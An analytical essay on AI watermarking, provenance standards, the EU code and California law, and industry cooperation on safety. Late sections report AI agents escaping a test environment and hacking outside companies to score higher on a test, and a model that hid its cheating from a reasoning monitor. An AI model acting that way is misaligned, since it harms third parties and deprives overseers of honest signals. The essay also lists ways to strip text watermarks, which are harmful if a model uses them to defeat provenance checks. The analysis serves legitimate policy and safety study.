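The code's signatories must make best efforts to keep any metadata marks already on files that people put into their AI systems. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing marks and must not offer tools made for that purpose. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories that run a platform are only "encouraged" to preserve marks on the content people post, which is the step at which all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test failed.

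Signatories must provide a free tool to check for their marks, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers always get free and unlimited access. The tool must show whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Signatories must also delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it, which partly addresses the concern of a reporter who doesn't want to leave sensitive material with a company.

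A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that can still read the old marks, and a signatory that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities. So if Google and OpenAI ended their partnership, each would still have to make sure that the marks on the pictures it had already marked could be read.

Under the European Commission's code, companies must test their marks against common alterations such as compression, screenshots, printing and rescanning, and against deliberate attacks. The code sets no minimum score, and until someone develops accepted benchmarks, each company tests against its own. Authorities can demand a company's documentation and access to its tools, but the company has no duty to publish its test results. Under the code, signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

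Google, which signed, objects that overlapping labels confuse people. The concern is reasonable, as one video could carry a visible mark from its generator, a disclosure from its publisher and a label from the platform. If these use different words, viewers may think they mean different things. However, most of the required marks are invisible, and a single label can draw on two hidden layers. The confusion comes from the separate notices companies add, so agreeing on their wording would reduce it more than removing hidden marks would. The EU has published common icons for these notices, but using them is optional.

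### Four routes to a shared check

A free detector from every company still leaves a journalist with many websites to visit. The code therefore requires every signatory to make its watermark detector work with others by 2 February 2027, using at least one of four routes:

| Route | How it works | What someone has to build or agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Common access method | Checking software sends a file to several companies' detectors in the same format | A public industry standard for the requests and answers |
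| Public signpost | A mark that anyone can read names the right detector | The format of the signpost |
| Consortium detector | A group of signatories runs one detector for all its members | Costs, control and protection of each member's secrets |
| Something else | Any method that works comparably well | Proof that it does |

First, a shared service reduces engineering work. If 10 companies each have their own watermark and 20 platforms want to read them all, they need 200 separate connections. With a shared service, each company and platform connects once, for a total of 30.

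The routes differ more in their false alarms, which increase as a platform runs more independent detectors. A common access method doesn't reduce them if the software still runs all ten detectors on every file, and neither does a consortium detector that contains ten separate decoders. A signpost does reduce them, because the software runs only the detector that the signpost identifies. Members of a consortium could get the same benefit by adopting one watermark, as Google's partners have done, but the code doesn't require this.

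### Why the consortium route is a negotiated public good

A consortium detector would be a public good, since anyone could use it free of charge. The code makes it hard for members to keep the consortium exclusive. Any other signatory, including a small firm, must be able to join. The detector must treat members' content alike and work with other detectors.

The legal duty makes it more expensive for a company to stay out of a shared detector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting the interoperability rule alone costs a company 3, and that a shared detector costs 5 in total however many companies join. Without the duty, each of five companies would rather pay nothing and let the other four build the detector. With it, each must pay either 3 to comply alone or 1 if all five share the cost. Two companies are enough to start, since each would pay 2.5, and every new member lowers the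 cost for the rest.

The companies still have to negotiate how to divide the cost and who controls the result. Each company is better off cooperating if it pays less than 3, so a large company might agree to pay 2.6 while four others pay 0.6 each, or they might fail to agree before the deadline. A member also has to trust the group with its decoder, or run the decoder itself and answer the group's requests. The code allows safeguards for confidential technical information but leaves the members to design them.

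One company could also offer to pay for everything in return for running the service, and Google's public detector already comes close to this. Google and OpenAI have signed the provider section of the code, but Nvidia and Kakao, the other two companies whose marks the detector reads, are not listed as signatories. Google now chooses its partners. For the detector to qualify as a consortium's, Google would have to open it to any signatory that wanted to join. A signatory that doesn't want to depend on Google can choose a signpost or the common access method instead, which gives smaller companies some bargaining power. The risk is that they all choose different routes that are each legal but work poorly together.

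### Who signed, and who didn't

By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the provider section, up from 82 at the time of Indicator's August test. The deployer section had 219 signatories, and because some organisations had signed both, the total was 266. The provider list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Synthesia. It also includes many little-known firms, since about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, young companies.

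Black Forest Labs is an important signatory because its open-weight Flux models run inside many other companies' apps. The code encourages model developers to build a watermark into the model, as Rijsbosch and colleagues had suggested, but does not require it. Stability AI, the other developer behind most of those apps, is not on the provider list.

Adobe, Amazon and TikTok are also missing from the list, although all three sit on C2PA's steering committee. Apple, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno and xAI are missing too. Absence is weaker evidence of free-riding than it would have been with a voluntary pledge, because Article 50 applies to these companies anyway if they offer generators in the EU. A company may be absent because it prefers to defend its own method, especially if it already follows C2PA and doubts that the code would make its legal position much safer.

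The code also provides for task forces in which signatories would keep improving the system by sharing good practice, comparing methods and helping to develop benchmarks. In mid-November, the Commission's page still listed two task forces as "to be launched in September 2026" and reported no meetings or results. By contrast, the task force for the Commission's separate code on general-purpose AI models held its fourth meeting in July. If the delay continues, companies will have to meet the February deadline without the task forces that were meant to help them agree on common methods.

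### The first test of the detectors

The census of detectors by Indicator and WITNESS came just after both laws took effect. They used traffic estimates from two analytics firms to choose 13 providers that appeared to pass California's million-user threshold. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't make photorealistic images or video.

Seven of the 13 companies had no dedicated public detector, which Indicator described as "in seeming contravention" of the law. The testers ran 243 checks, and only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised all the images made by its own company's tool.

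The missing detectors are better evidence of a breach in California than in the EU. The EU's four-month extension still covered systems already on the market, while California's law applied at once to any provider with more than a million users. Traffic estimates can be wrong, but a company far above that threshold can't easily use that as an excuse. Seven of the 13 companies had also not signed the EU code by November, though they may not be the same seven that lacked detectors.

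The result for the six existing detectors is harder to interpret, because a detector failed this standard if it missed a single image. A detector that finds 99.7% of marked images, as SynthID-O did in Google's test, would have about a 95% chance of finding all 20 marked images in a test. If all six were that good, most or all should have passed a test of that size. Either the companies' tools marked or recognised images less reliably than that, or the testers' images were altered more heavily than Google's.

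The test is also four months old. Google has since opened its shared detector, and the EU's grace period has ended. Repeating the test in December would give a fair first measure of what Article 50 has changed, because few providers could still claim that the duty did not yet apply to them.

### What the laws added, and what remains unenforced

Text marking gives the clearest evidence that the law changed behaviour. Several companies were already marking images before August, so it is hard to tell how much of the later progress would have happened anyway. But Article 50 covers text, which the White House commitment on marking, the elections accord and California's law all left out. Uuk reports that Anthropic, alongside several other major providers, adopted its text watermark to comply with the AI Act. xAI gave the same reason. OpenAI marks text where European law applies but apparently not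 in North America, which is hard to explain by a general change in company policy.

The laws also created duties that outsiders can enforce. The Brennan Center could only ask the accord's signatories for information, but an authority acting under Article 50 can demand it.

It is less clear whether anyone will use these powers. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August. No fine over marking appears to have become public in either jurisdiction by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for information in November, but about safety incidents involving their models rather than marking. At a meeting that month, national representatives discussed their experience of market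 surveillance and prohibited practices.

This order of priorities is defensible, because a rogue AI agent that breaks into another company's systems is more urgent than a missing watermark. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, and that the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Probably fewer people work on marking, though national authorities share the work.

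Marking cases also pose technical problems. Just before the rules took effect, experts warned in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. A regulator trying to prove that a watermark is too weak has no agreed benchmark, and the company can answer that a stronger watermark wasn't technically feasible. Proving that a company has no detector is much easier. Indicator did it from the outside, and a Californian city attorney could do the same within hours.

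Platforms have so far faced the least legal risk from either law. California's 2025 amendment changes this on 1 January 2027 for social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to look for provenance data in the files they distribute, show users what they find and, where technically feasible, stop knowingly removing it. The rule covers only data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so it probably applies to Content Credentials but not to a proprietary watermark such as SynthID.

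From the same date, sites where people download AI models may not knowingly offer generators that add no disclosures. This is the first rule in either law aimed at sites like Hugging Face and Civitai, which host many such generators. It could make a site responsible for models whose developers have stopped maintaining them or closed down, if a court accepts that the site knew the models added no disclosures. It doesn't remove the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

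## Why did companies take part, and why did they hold back?

xAI said that European law led it to watermark Grok's text. But C2PA's founders started work more than five years before that law required anyone to mark anything, and Google released its first watermark almost three years before. Legal duty therefore can't be the whole explanation. Companies may also have feared future regulation or worried about their reputation. They may have wanted to sell to media and business customers, influence the standard, keep AI-made content out of their training data, or protect the public.

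Most direct evidence about motives comes from the companies, which have an interest in mentioning public benefit first. Unflattering statements, such as a company saying it is only complying with a law, deserve more weight. The timing of participation is a more independent test, because each motive would lead different companies to take part at different times.

| Explanation | Who should take part | When |
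|---|---|---|
| Fear of regulation | The companies lawmakers are most likely to target | While lawmakers are still debating, and with loose promises |
| Legal duty | Every company the law covers, willing or not | Close to the deadline, and mainly where the law applies |
| Reputation | Companies caught up in a scandal, and their closest rivals | Soon after the scandal |
| Sales | Companies with news, media or corporate customers | When those customers want it, whatever the law |
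| Influence over the standard | Companies whose products or methods the standard could affect | Before the rules are final |
| Protection of training data | Companies that train large models on web content | Once the web holds a lot of AI-made content, and with text first |
| Concern for the public | Companies whose tools could do the most harm | As soon as a method works, even if it costs them customers |

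### Company decisions beside outside events

*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) describes three kinds of incident that worried policymakers: sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, a deepfake scam that cost a financial firm $25 million, and fakes of politicians before elections. The table lists these alongside what companies did.

| Date | What companies did | Laws, elections and scandals |
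|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft and others founded C2PA | The European Commission proposed the AI Act two months later |
| Autumn 2022 to January 2023 | OpenAI developed a text watermark, launched ChatGPT and released a text classifier | Alarm about students cheating with ChatGPT |
| July to September 2023 | Fifteen companies made the White House commitments; Google launched SynthID; OpenAI put DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT | President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October |
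| January to February 2024 | OpenAI began adding credentials to DALL·E 3 images; Google joined C2PA; 20 companies signed the elections accord | The Swift deepfakes, the fake Biden calls and news of the $25 million scam |
| May 2024 | OpenAI joined C2PA; Google extended SynthID to text | EU governments gave the AI Act final approval |
| August to October 2024 | Meta and Amazon joined C2PA; Google published its text watermark | The AI Act entered into force; California passed its transparency law; the US election was weeks away |
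| May 2026 | OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs adopted SynthID | EU and California marking duties were less than three months away |
| July to August 2026 | Google and Anthropic signed the EU code; Anthropic announced a text watermark | Both laws began to apply on 2 August |
| October 2026 | OpenAI announced text marking in the EU; Google opened its shared detector | The US midterms were a month away, and the EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December |

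Four of the explanations predict a burst of activity between July 2023 and October 2024, because new rules, elections and scandals all came in that period. Activity in those months therefore can't show which of these pressures mattered. Years when one of them was missing are more useful.

### Fear of regulation and bad publicity

The White House commitments look like an attempt to get ahead of regulation. They came from the companies most likely to face new rules, their wording was loose, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations arrived. But the commitments did not start the technical work. Google launched SynthID five weeks after the first companies signed, too soon to have built it in response. OpenAI had already begun serious discussions about marking images in early 2023, according to the case study it wrote for Partnership on AI. The prospect of rules probably affected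 what the companies promised and when they announced it more than whether they worked on the problem.

Fear of regulation is a plausible explanation for the pledges of 2023 and 2024, but a weak one for the founding of C2PA, whose standard many of those pledges relied on. The coalition began before the AI Act was proposed, and most of its founders were not companies that an AI law would target.

Scandals explain some of the companies' decisions better than others. Google joined C2PA about two weeks after the Swift deepfakes spread, but a company of its size would probably need longer than that to agree to join a standards body and its steering committee. The clearest response to a scandal is OpenAI's text classifier of January 2023. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the company was trying to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". Its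 researchers were already working on a watermark, which would have been much more accurate, but the company released the classifier, then withdrew it six months later because it was so often wrong. Bad publicity led OpenAI to take a quick, visible step that lost it few customers.

OpenAI's case study also says the company marked images partly to match or exceed its industry partners' commitments, which would support its position as a leader in the ethical use of AI. This is only the company's account, but it is believable because keeping up with rivals is not an especially noble reason. It could also explain why four large developers joined C2PA in little more than seven months, since OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each had a reason not to be left out once Google had joined.

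Reputation did not have the same effect in 2026. Companies signed no joint pledge for the midterms, although campaigns were using far more synthetic media than in 2024. xAI's scandal over sexualised images did not lead it to join C2PA's steering committee or sign the EU code. Concern about reputation can explain why companies join efforts that require little of them, but the table has no case where it clearly led a company to accept a large burden.

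### Customers and influence

Some C2PA members, such as Truepic and DigiCert, sell provenance products, so they had an obvious commercial reason to join. That would lead us to expect them to join early without any law requiring it, and they did.

For AI developers, the evidence of customer demand is weaker and comes later. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI advertises to business customers that its content comes with marks they can pass on "without additional investment", and it offers them a service for checking files. PPC Land reports that Google is testing its own checking service with companies that include Fox Sports. But OpenAI presents its offer as help with customers' own legal duties, so this demand depends largely on the law.

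Customers can also give a company reasons not to mark AI-generated content. PPC Land cites a finding from New York University's business school that labelling advertisements as AI-made cut their click-through rate by 31.5%. That finding concerns visible labels, and a watermark can be hidden, but an advertiser might still avoid the mark if a platform would turn it into a label, as YouTube does. Sales are therefore a good explanation for the specialists' decisions but only a minor one for the big developers'.

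Companies that wanted to influence C2PA's rules would probably join before those rules were settled. The four large developers joined two years after its first full specification, which is late, but before it had a conformance programme or an official trust list. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported files that Claude produces, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), but C2PA does not list it as a member. Since the format is free to use, members that pay for a seat must want something else, most likely the vote that comes with it. The seat may also be good publicity, and the joining dates don't show whether companies wanted the vote or the publicity.

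Companies also had a say in the European rules. In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published the day after the code, OpenAI said it had contributed to the drafting alongside hundreds of others, and urged regulators to stay flexible about the limits of current techniques. The final code called for the two layers of marking that OpenAI's images already carried. That suited OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying produced the rule, since experts had independently reached the same conclusion. The chance to influence the rules explains moderately well why companies joined the drafting, but it is a poor explanation for why they marked their output.

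### Keeping AI-made content out of training data

Models can deteriorate if they train on too much AI-made content, and developers collect much of their training data from the web. A company able to recognise AI-made text could filter it out without opening its detector to anyone else. This fits how Google handled its text watermark.

This explanation has two problems. First, Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. Filtering out everyone's output would therefore require developers to share text detectors, and Google's shared detector doesn't recognize text watermarks from OpenAI or Anthropic. Second, OpenAI trains on web text like its rivals, so if this were the motive, it would have been keen to watermark ChatGPT's enormous output early, but it waited almost four years.

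A text watermark could also help a developer catch a rival copying its model, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the mark. Watermarking would then benefit the developer itself. But Anthropic's long explanation of its watermark doesn't mention this use, and neither does OpenAI's 2024 account of its research. These omissions are only weak evidence against the motive, since a company might not advertise such a plan, but there is no direct evidence so far that it influenced any company's decision.

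### How a text watermark works

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between text and images. The same companies make both and face the same politicians and journalists over both, but they risk losing more customers by marking text. Many people who use a chatbot to write an essay or a report want to present the result as their own, while fewer people who generate illustrations want to hide that they used AI.

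The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out an early method at OpenAI in autumn 2022. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. In his method, a secret key and the last few words of the text determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If p is the model's probability for a word, the model writes the word with the highest value of

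r^(1/p).

A word with a 60% probability is still chosen 60% of the time, so the writing doesn't get worse on average. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r. Someone with the key can recompute r for every word in a passage without knowing the prompt, and add up the scores −ln(1 − r). Each word scores 1 on average in ordinary text, and 1.5 on average when the model chose between two equally likely words.

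If a marked passage has 200 words and every one was a choice of this kind, its expected total is 300, compared with 200 for unmarked text. Random variation in unmarked text is typically only about 14 points (the square root of 200), so the mark is obvious. If only one word in five offered a choice and the rest were certain, the expected total would be 220, which unmarked text could easily reach by chance. Short passages and mathematics are therefore hard to check. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the model has no real choice to make, so it cannot add a mark there.

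### Google marked text in 2024

On 14 May 2024, Google announced that SynthID could mark text, according to an article in The Verge quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the method in *Nature* that October, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

They replaced Aaronson's single draw with a tournament. With three rounds, for example, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the same word may appear more than once. The key gives each candidate a score for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and the model writes the final winner. The detector looks for words with unusually high scores and doesn't need to run the language model.

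Google tested whether users noticed the marking by comparing marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. It found no significant difference in how often people gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate test, human raters who saw both kinds of answer side by side found no difference in quality. Google also released the code for free.

That shows a text watermark need not make the writing worse, at least with this version of the method. But users' ratings of answers don't measure what OpenAI feared, which was that users would leave if a teacher could check where an answer came from. Google also limited that danger by tightly restricting who could use the detector. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a blog post of August 2026, Aaronson called Google's decision to mark text admirable but of limited use to his academic colleagues, who wanted to know whether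 their students were cheating.

Google marked text before any law required it to and while its main rival did not, which counts against a simple version of the competition argument. But almost nobody outside Google can read the mark, so it drives away few customers and does the public little good.

### OpenAI kept its text watermark back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's method for detecting ChatGPT text had been ready for about a year. OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, which reproduces the opening of the Journal's article, says that staff had argued for roughly two years about releasing it. One person told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The Decoder noted that the reported accuracy of 99.9% applied only to passages that were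 long enough.

The documents included two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded from these figures that a watermark would be ineffective and would put a company at a competitive disadvantage as long as people could choose among several good chatbots.

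The surveys show why this is a public goods problem. Most people wanted detection, but OpenAI stood to lose business from its own users. In Askell and colleagues' terms, exposure was high, because a company that was the only one to mark its text could lose business to its competitors. Survey answers are only a rough guide to behavior, and using ChatGPT less is not the same as leaving it, but OpenAI's managers had to decide with the figures they had.

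Aaronson's recollection supports the Journal's account. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a competitor without one. He isn't neutral, because he was closely involved and wanted the company to release his method. The Journal may also have relied on some of the same people. But he had made the same point more generally in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), where he said every company was "leery of doing this unilaterally".

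OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back its text watermark. In an update to its May 2024 announcement, it said the watermark was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but that people could remove it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting the characters. The company also worried about stigmatising people who write in English as a second language and use AI for help. It had prioritised images, audio and video because it thought they carried higher risks, and it pointed out that even a low false-positive rate would produce many errors across a huge volume of text.

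These concerns are serious, but some explain the decision better than others. Easy removal did not stop OpenAI from attaching metadata to its images, even though it had said a screenshot could remove the metadata. Aaronson argued that most academic cheats don't make much effort, so a text mark would catch many of them even if a determined person could remove it. The higher risk of images is a good reason to develop an image mark first, but a weaker reason to hold back a text mark that was reportedly finished.

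The worry about unfair accusations is stronger, because a rare false alarm could still get an honest student punished. Even a perfectly accurate watermark would expose people who had used ChatGPT only to improve their English. But both harms depend on who can use the detector. OpenAI could have watermarked its text and limited access to the detector, as Google was already doing.

### OpenAI marked text when the law required it

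On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for eligible users in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes this as a response to the AI Act. Reece (2026), a software developer who opposes text watermarking, quoted the company as saying that it was not making the feature "a global default at launch".

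The method was still not hard to defeat. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's own tests. With a 1% false-alarm target, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, and it fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. These rates look much worse than the 99.9% the Journal reported in 2024, but that figure was for longer text, and OpenAI may have changed its method since then.

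| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Where it applies by default | Gemini's text models | Worldwide, for new Claude models | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU |
| Who could check at launch | A restricted group | Nobody outside; a public service was planned | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Main reason given | Identifying synthetic text and limiting misuse | Complying with the AI Act | Complying with the AI Act |

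Comparing OpenAI's text in Europe and America is a cleaner test than comparing its text and images, because text marks are both technically weaker and commercially riskier than image marks. The text watermark is equally easy to remove in both places, and false alarms are equally likely. If anything, concern for people who write English as a second language should have made the company more cautious in the EU, where they make up a larger share of English-language writers. The main difference is that the AI Act requires text marking and no American law does, although Aaronson had hoped that California's would.

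OpenAI introduced the mark first in a region where it had a legal deadline, although it could have run a trial in any country at any time since 2023. The company said that starting in one region would give it room to learn from real use and feedback. That is a sensible way to introduce an uncertain technology, and OpenAI may extend the mark later. Business customers anywhere can already turn it on.

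Anthropic made the more expensive choice and marked text worldwide because, it said, it didn't yet have a reliable way to limit the mark by region. It said it would keep looking at other approaches. Information Age reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions over the plan, including a software engineer outside the EU who objected to marking work he had paid for. It also cited analysts at the research firm Gartner, who expected some employees to switch to tools their employers hadn't approved. Nobody has published a count of the customers who left, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI's survey predicted real behaviour.

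Legal duty is therefore the best explanation for text marking at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies gave it as their reason, even though it doesn't flatter them, and both acted within weeks or months of the rules taking effect. OpenAI's geographical limit also fits this explanation closely. Legal duty is a weaker explanation for image marking, because OpenAI had put credentials on images more than two years before the laws applied. Its May 2026 announcement presented the image watermark as a way to build trust, and the company mentioned the AI Act only when it added text to the page in October. Approaching deadlines may still have sped up the spread of SynthID, which had one outside partner in May 2025 and five by July 2026.

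Fear of losing customers best explains the delay. Internal documents, an insider's recollection and the later pattern of marking all support this explanation, although the technical objections probably made it easier for OpenAI's managers to say no.

Concern for the public was real but not strong enough on its own to determine what companies did. Some OpenAI employees, including people who had helped build the watermark, argued that the objections to releasing it were small compared with the good it could do. Google marked its text voluntarily, and several companies marked images when they had little to lose by it. But between 2022 and 2026, no company in the table voluntarily gave the public a reliable way to recognise its chatbot's writing. If OpenAI extended its text watermark to the United States without a new law requiring it, or opened the detector to teachers before it was required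 to, that would be good evidence that concern for the public matters more than this record suggests.

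## Do these results carry over to harder problems?

OpenAI put marks on its pictures more than two years before any law required them, but it held back a text watermark that might have cost it customers. Slowing the development of AI could cost a company far more than that, while warning a rival about a hacker costs almost nothing. Whether the media record is a guide to these other tasks depends on what made marking easy or hard. Six features seem to matter most:

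- *Cost of going first*: the money, staff time and delay a company accepts if it starts before its rivals.
- *Competitive loss*: the customers or technical lead it gives up to rivals that don't take part.
- *Outside checking*: how easily a rival, journalist or regulator can see whether it is doing its part.
- *Partial value*: how much good the effort does when only some companies take part.
- *Private gain*: what a company gets from taking part that the others don't.
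- *Legal backing*: whether the law requires the effort, allows it or puts it at risk.

The contrast between images and text points to competitive loss as an explanation, but it is only one comparison within one field. Two older schemes, in which competing platforms pool data to detect illegal or violent material, broaden the evidence somewhat.

### Matching known images of child abuse

In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a fingerprinting tool for finding copies of known child abuse images. The software converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square, producing a list of 144 numbers. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes the numbers only a little, so a copy still produces a close match.

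Microsoft gave the tool to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which keeps fingerprints of images that people have confirmed as illegal. A platform can compare uploads with those fingerprints without holding the images. US law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them.

Participation is therefore uneven. The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which Facebook and Instagram sent about 29 million and Apple sent 267. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, but dropped it the next year after privacy researchers objected. The counts include reports that didn't come from fingerprint matching, and a company can have a low count because it searches less or because it has fewer such images to find. Still, the number of images alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

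Where companies do look, the method works well because abusers share the same files repeatedly. Facebook found that copies or near-copies of earlier material made up more than 90% of what it reported in October and November 2020. Competition hardly matters here because no platform wants these users, the tool is free, and every match is useful even if no other platform is checking. The companies also agree on what to look for, since the images are illegal almost everywhere.

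Little of this applies to synthetic media. An AI-made picture is usually new, so a database of known files won't contain it unless the AI's developer stored a fingerprint of it. Most AI-made pictures are also legal.

### The shared database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist content in December 2016. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), now an independent nonprofit, which runs the database. A member that finds a terrorist video adds the video's fingerprint and a label to the database, and the others check their uploads against it. A match doesn't oblige them to remove anything, because each company applies its own rules.

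The hardest test came in March 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload, so up to 300,000 were posted before removal. People kept editing the video to escape detection, and Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with the other members. The episode showed that people who want to spread a file can still evade a database for at least a day.

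Definitions are harder to agree on here than they are for child abuse images. The founders started from a United Nations sanctions list, which left out many far-right attackers, and they later widened the rules. Outsiders can't inspect the database to see whether it contains news footage or legitimate political speech. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels", because a few companies can decide in private what the rest of the internet may show.

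GIFCT requires more of its members than C2PA does, such as banning terrorist content in their terms of service and publishing regular transparency reports. But the rivals that founded it had little to lose by cooperating, and governments were pressing all of them after a series of attacks. Both older schemes support the idea that rivals share detection data readily when the material is bad for all of them, but neither shows what happens when sharing hurts the company that does it.

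### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent for dangerous AI capabilities is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by leading AI developers. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as members when he testified to Congress in June. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, all the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about flaws in models, attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with models, and model abilities that could do great damage. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and the dangerous abilities include help with making biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts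 and lawyers spent about a year on the agreement's scope.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. Outsiders can't confirm how much they shared or what they held back. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion forum, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so readers can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The comment also says privacy has an advantage, since a company's lawyers may let staff send other developers a sensitive finding that they would never let them publish.

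This kind of sharing can work without every company taking part. Warnings can pass in two directions between two companies and in 30 among six, so each new member makes the sharing more useful, and the others still benefit if one company stays out. This makes it much more like fingerprint matching than like marking synthetic media to prevent deliberate deception, which a single unmarked generator is enough to defeat.

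The kind of information members share also matters. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese developers that copy their models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. All three companies lose money from this copying, so each gains privately from a warning.

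A company that reports its own model's misbehaviour gains much less. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. It isn't known whether the Forum's members had told each other about these incidents before the two firms' public disclosures. Knowing that would best show whether the agreement works for embarrassing findings.

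### Rivals that tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Both companies reported their results frankly. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, such as questions about drug synthesis. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 was, overall, at least as well aligned with its developers' intentions as Anthropic's models were. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, so they made fewer errors but also gave fewer answers.

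OpenAI and Anthropic each published findings favorable to the other, which is better evidence of cooperation than membership of a committee. They also kept safety separate from business. Weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Neither company risked much in the exercise. It covered models already on sale, so neither had to show the other an unreleased product or how it trained one, and a bad result couldn't delay a launch. A rival that could inspect training would learn commercial secrets.

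An outside evaluator avoids that problem. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun. No company has a comparable inspector for its watermarks.

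### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can read that text and notice, for example, that a model plans to cheat on a test. In an OpenAI experiment published in March 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer can therefore remove this warning sign by training against it, perhaps without meaning to.

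In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity in a joint paper. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. The researchers made these recommendations as individuals, and their employers didn't promise to follow them.

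On the six features, keeping reasoning readable looks less suited to cooperation than image marking. Developers give up little by doing it today, but a company might one day build a stronger or cheaper model that doesn't reason in words, and keeping reasoning readable would then mean giving up a lead. Checking is also hard, because developers usually show users a summary instead of the full reasoning, partly so that rivals can't train on it. Competitors can't see what a rival rewards during training either, though they can check its images for credentials.

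A company that can read its models' reasoning protects itself from its own models, whatever its rivals do. That private benefit may sustain the practice for some time without an agreement, but it will matter less to a company that comes to trust its models or falls behind its rivals.

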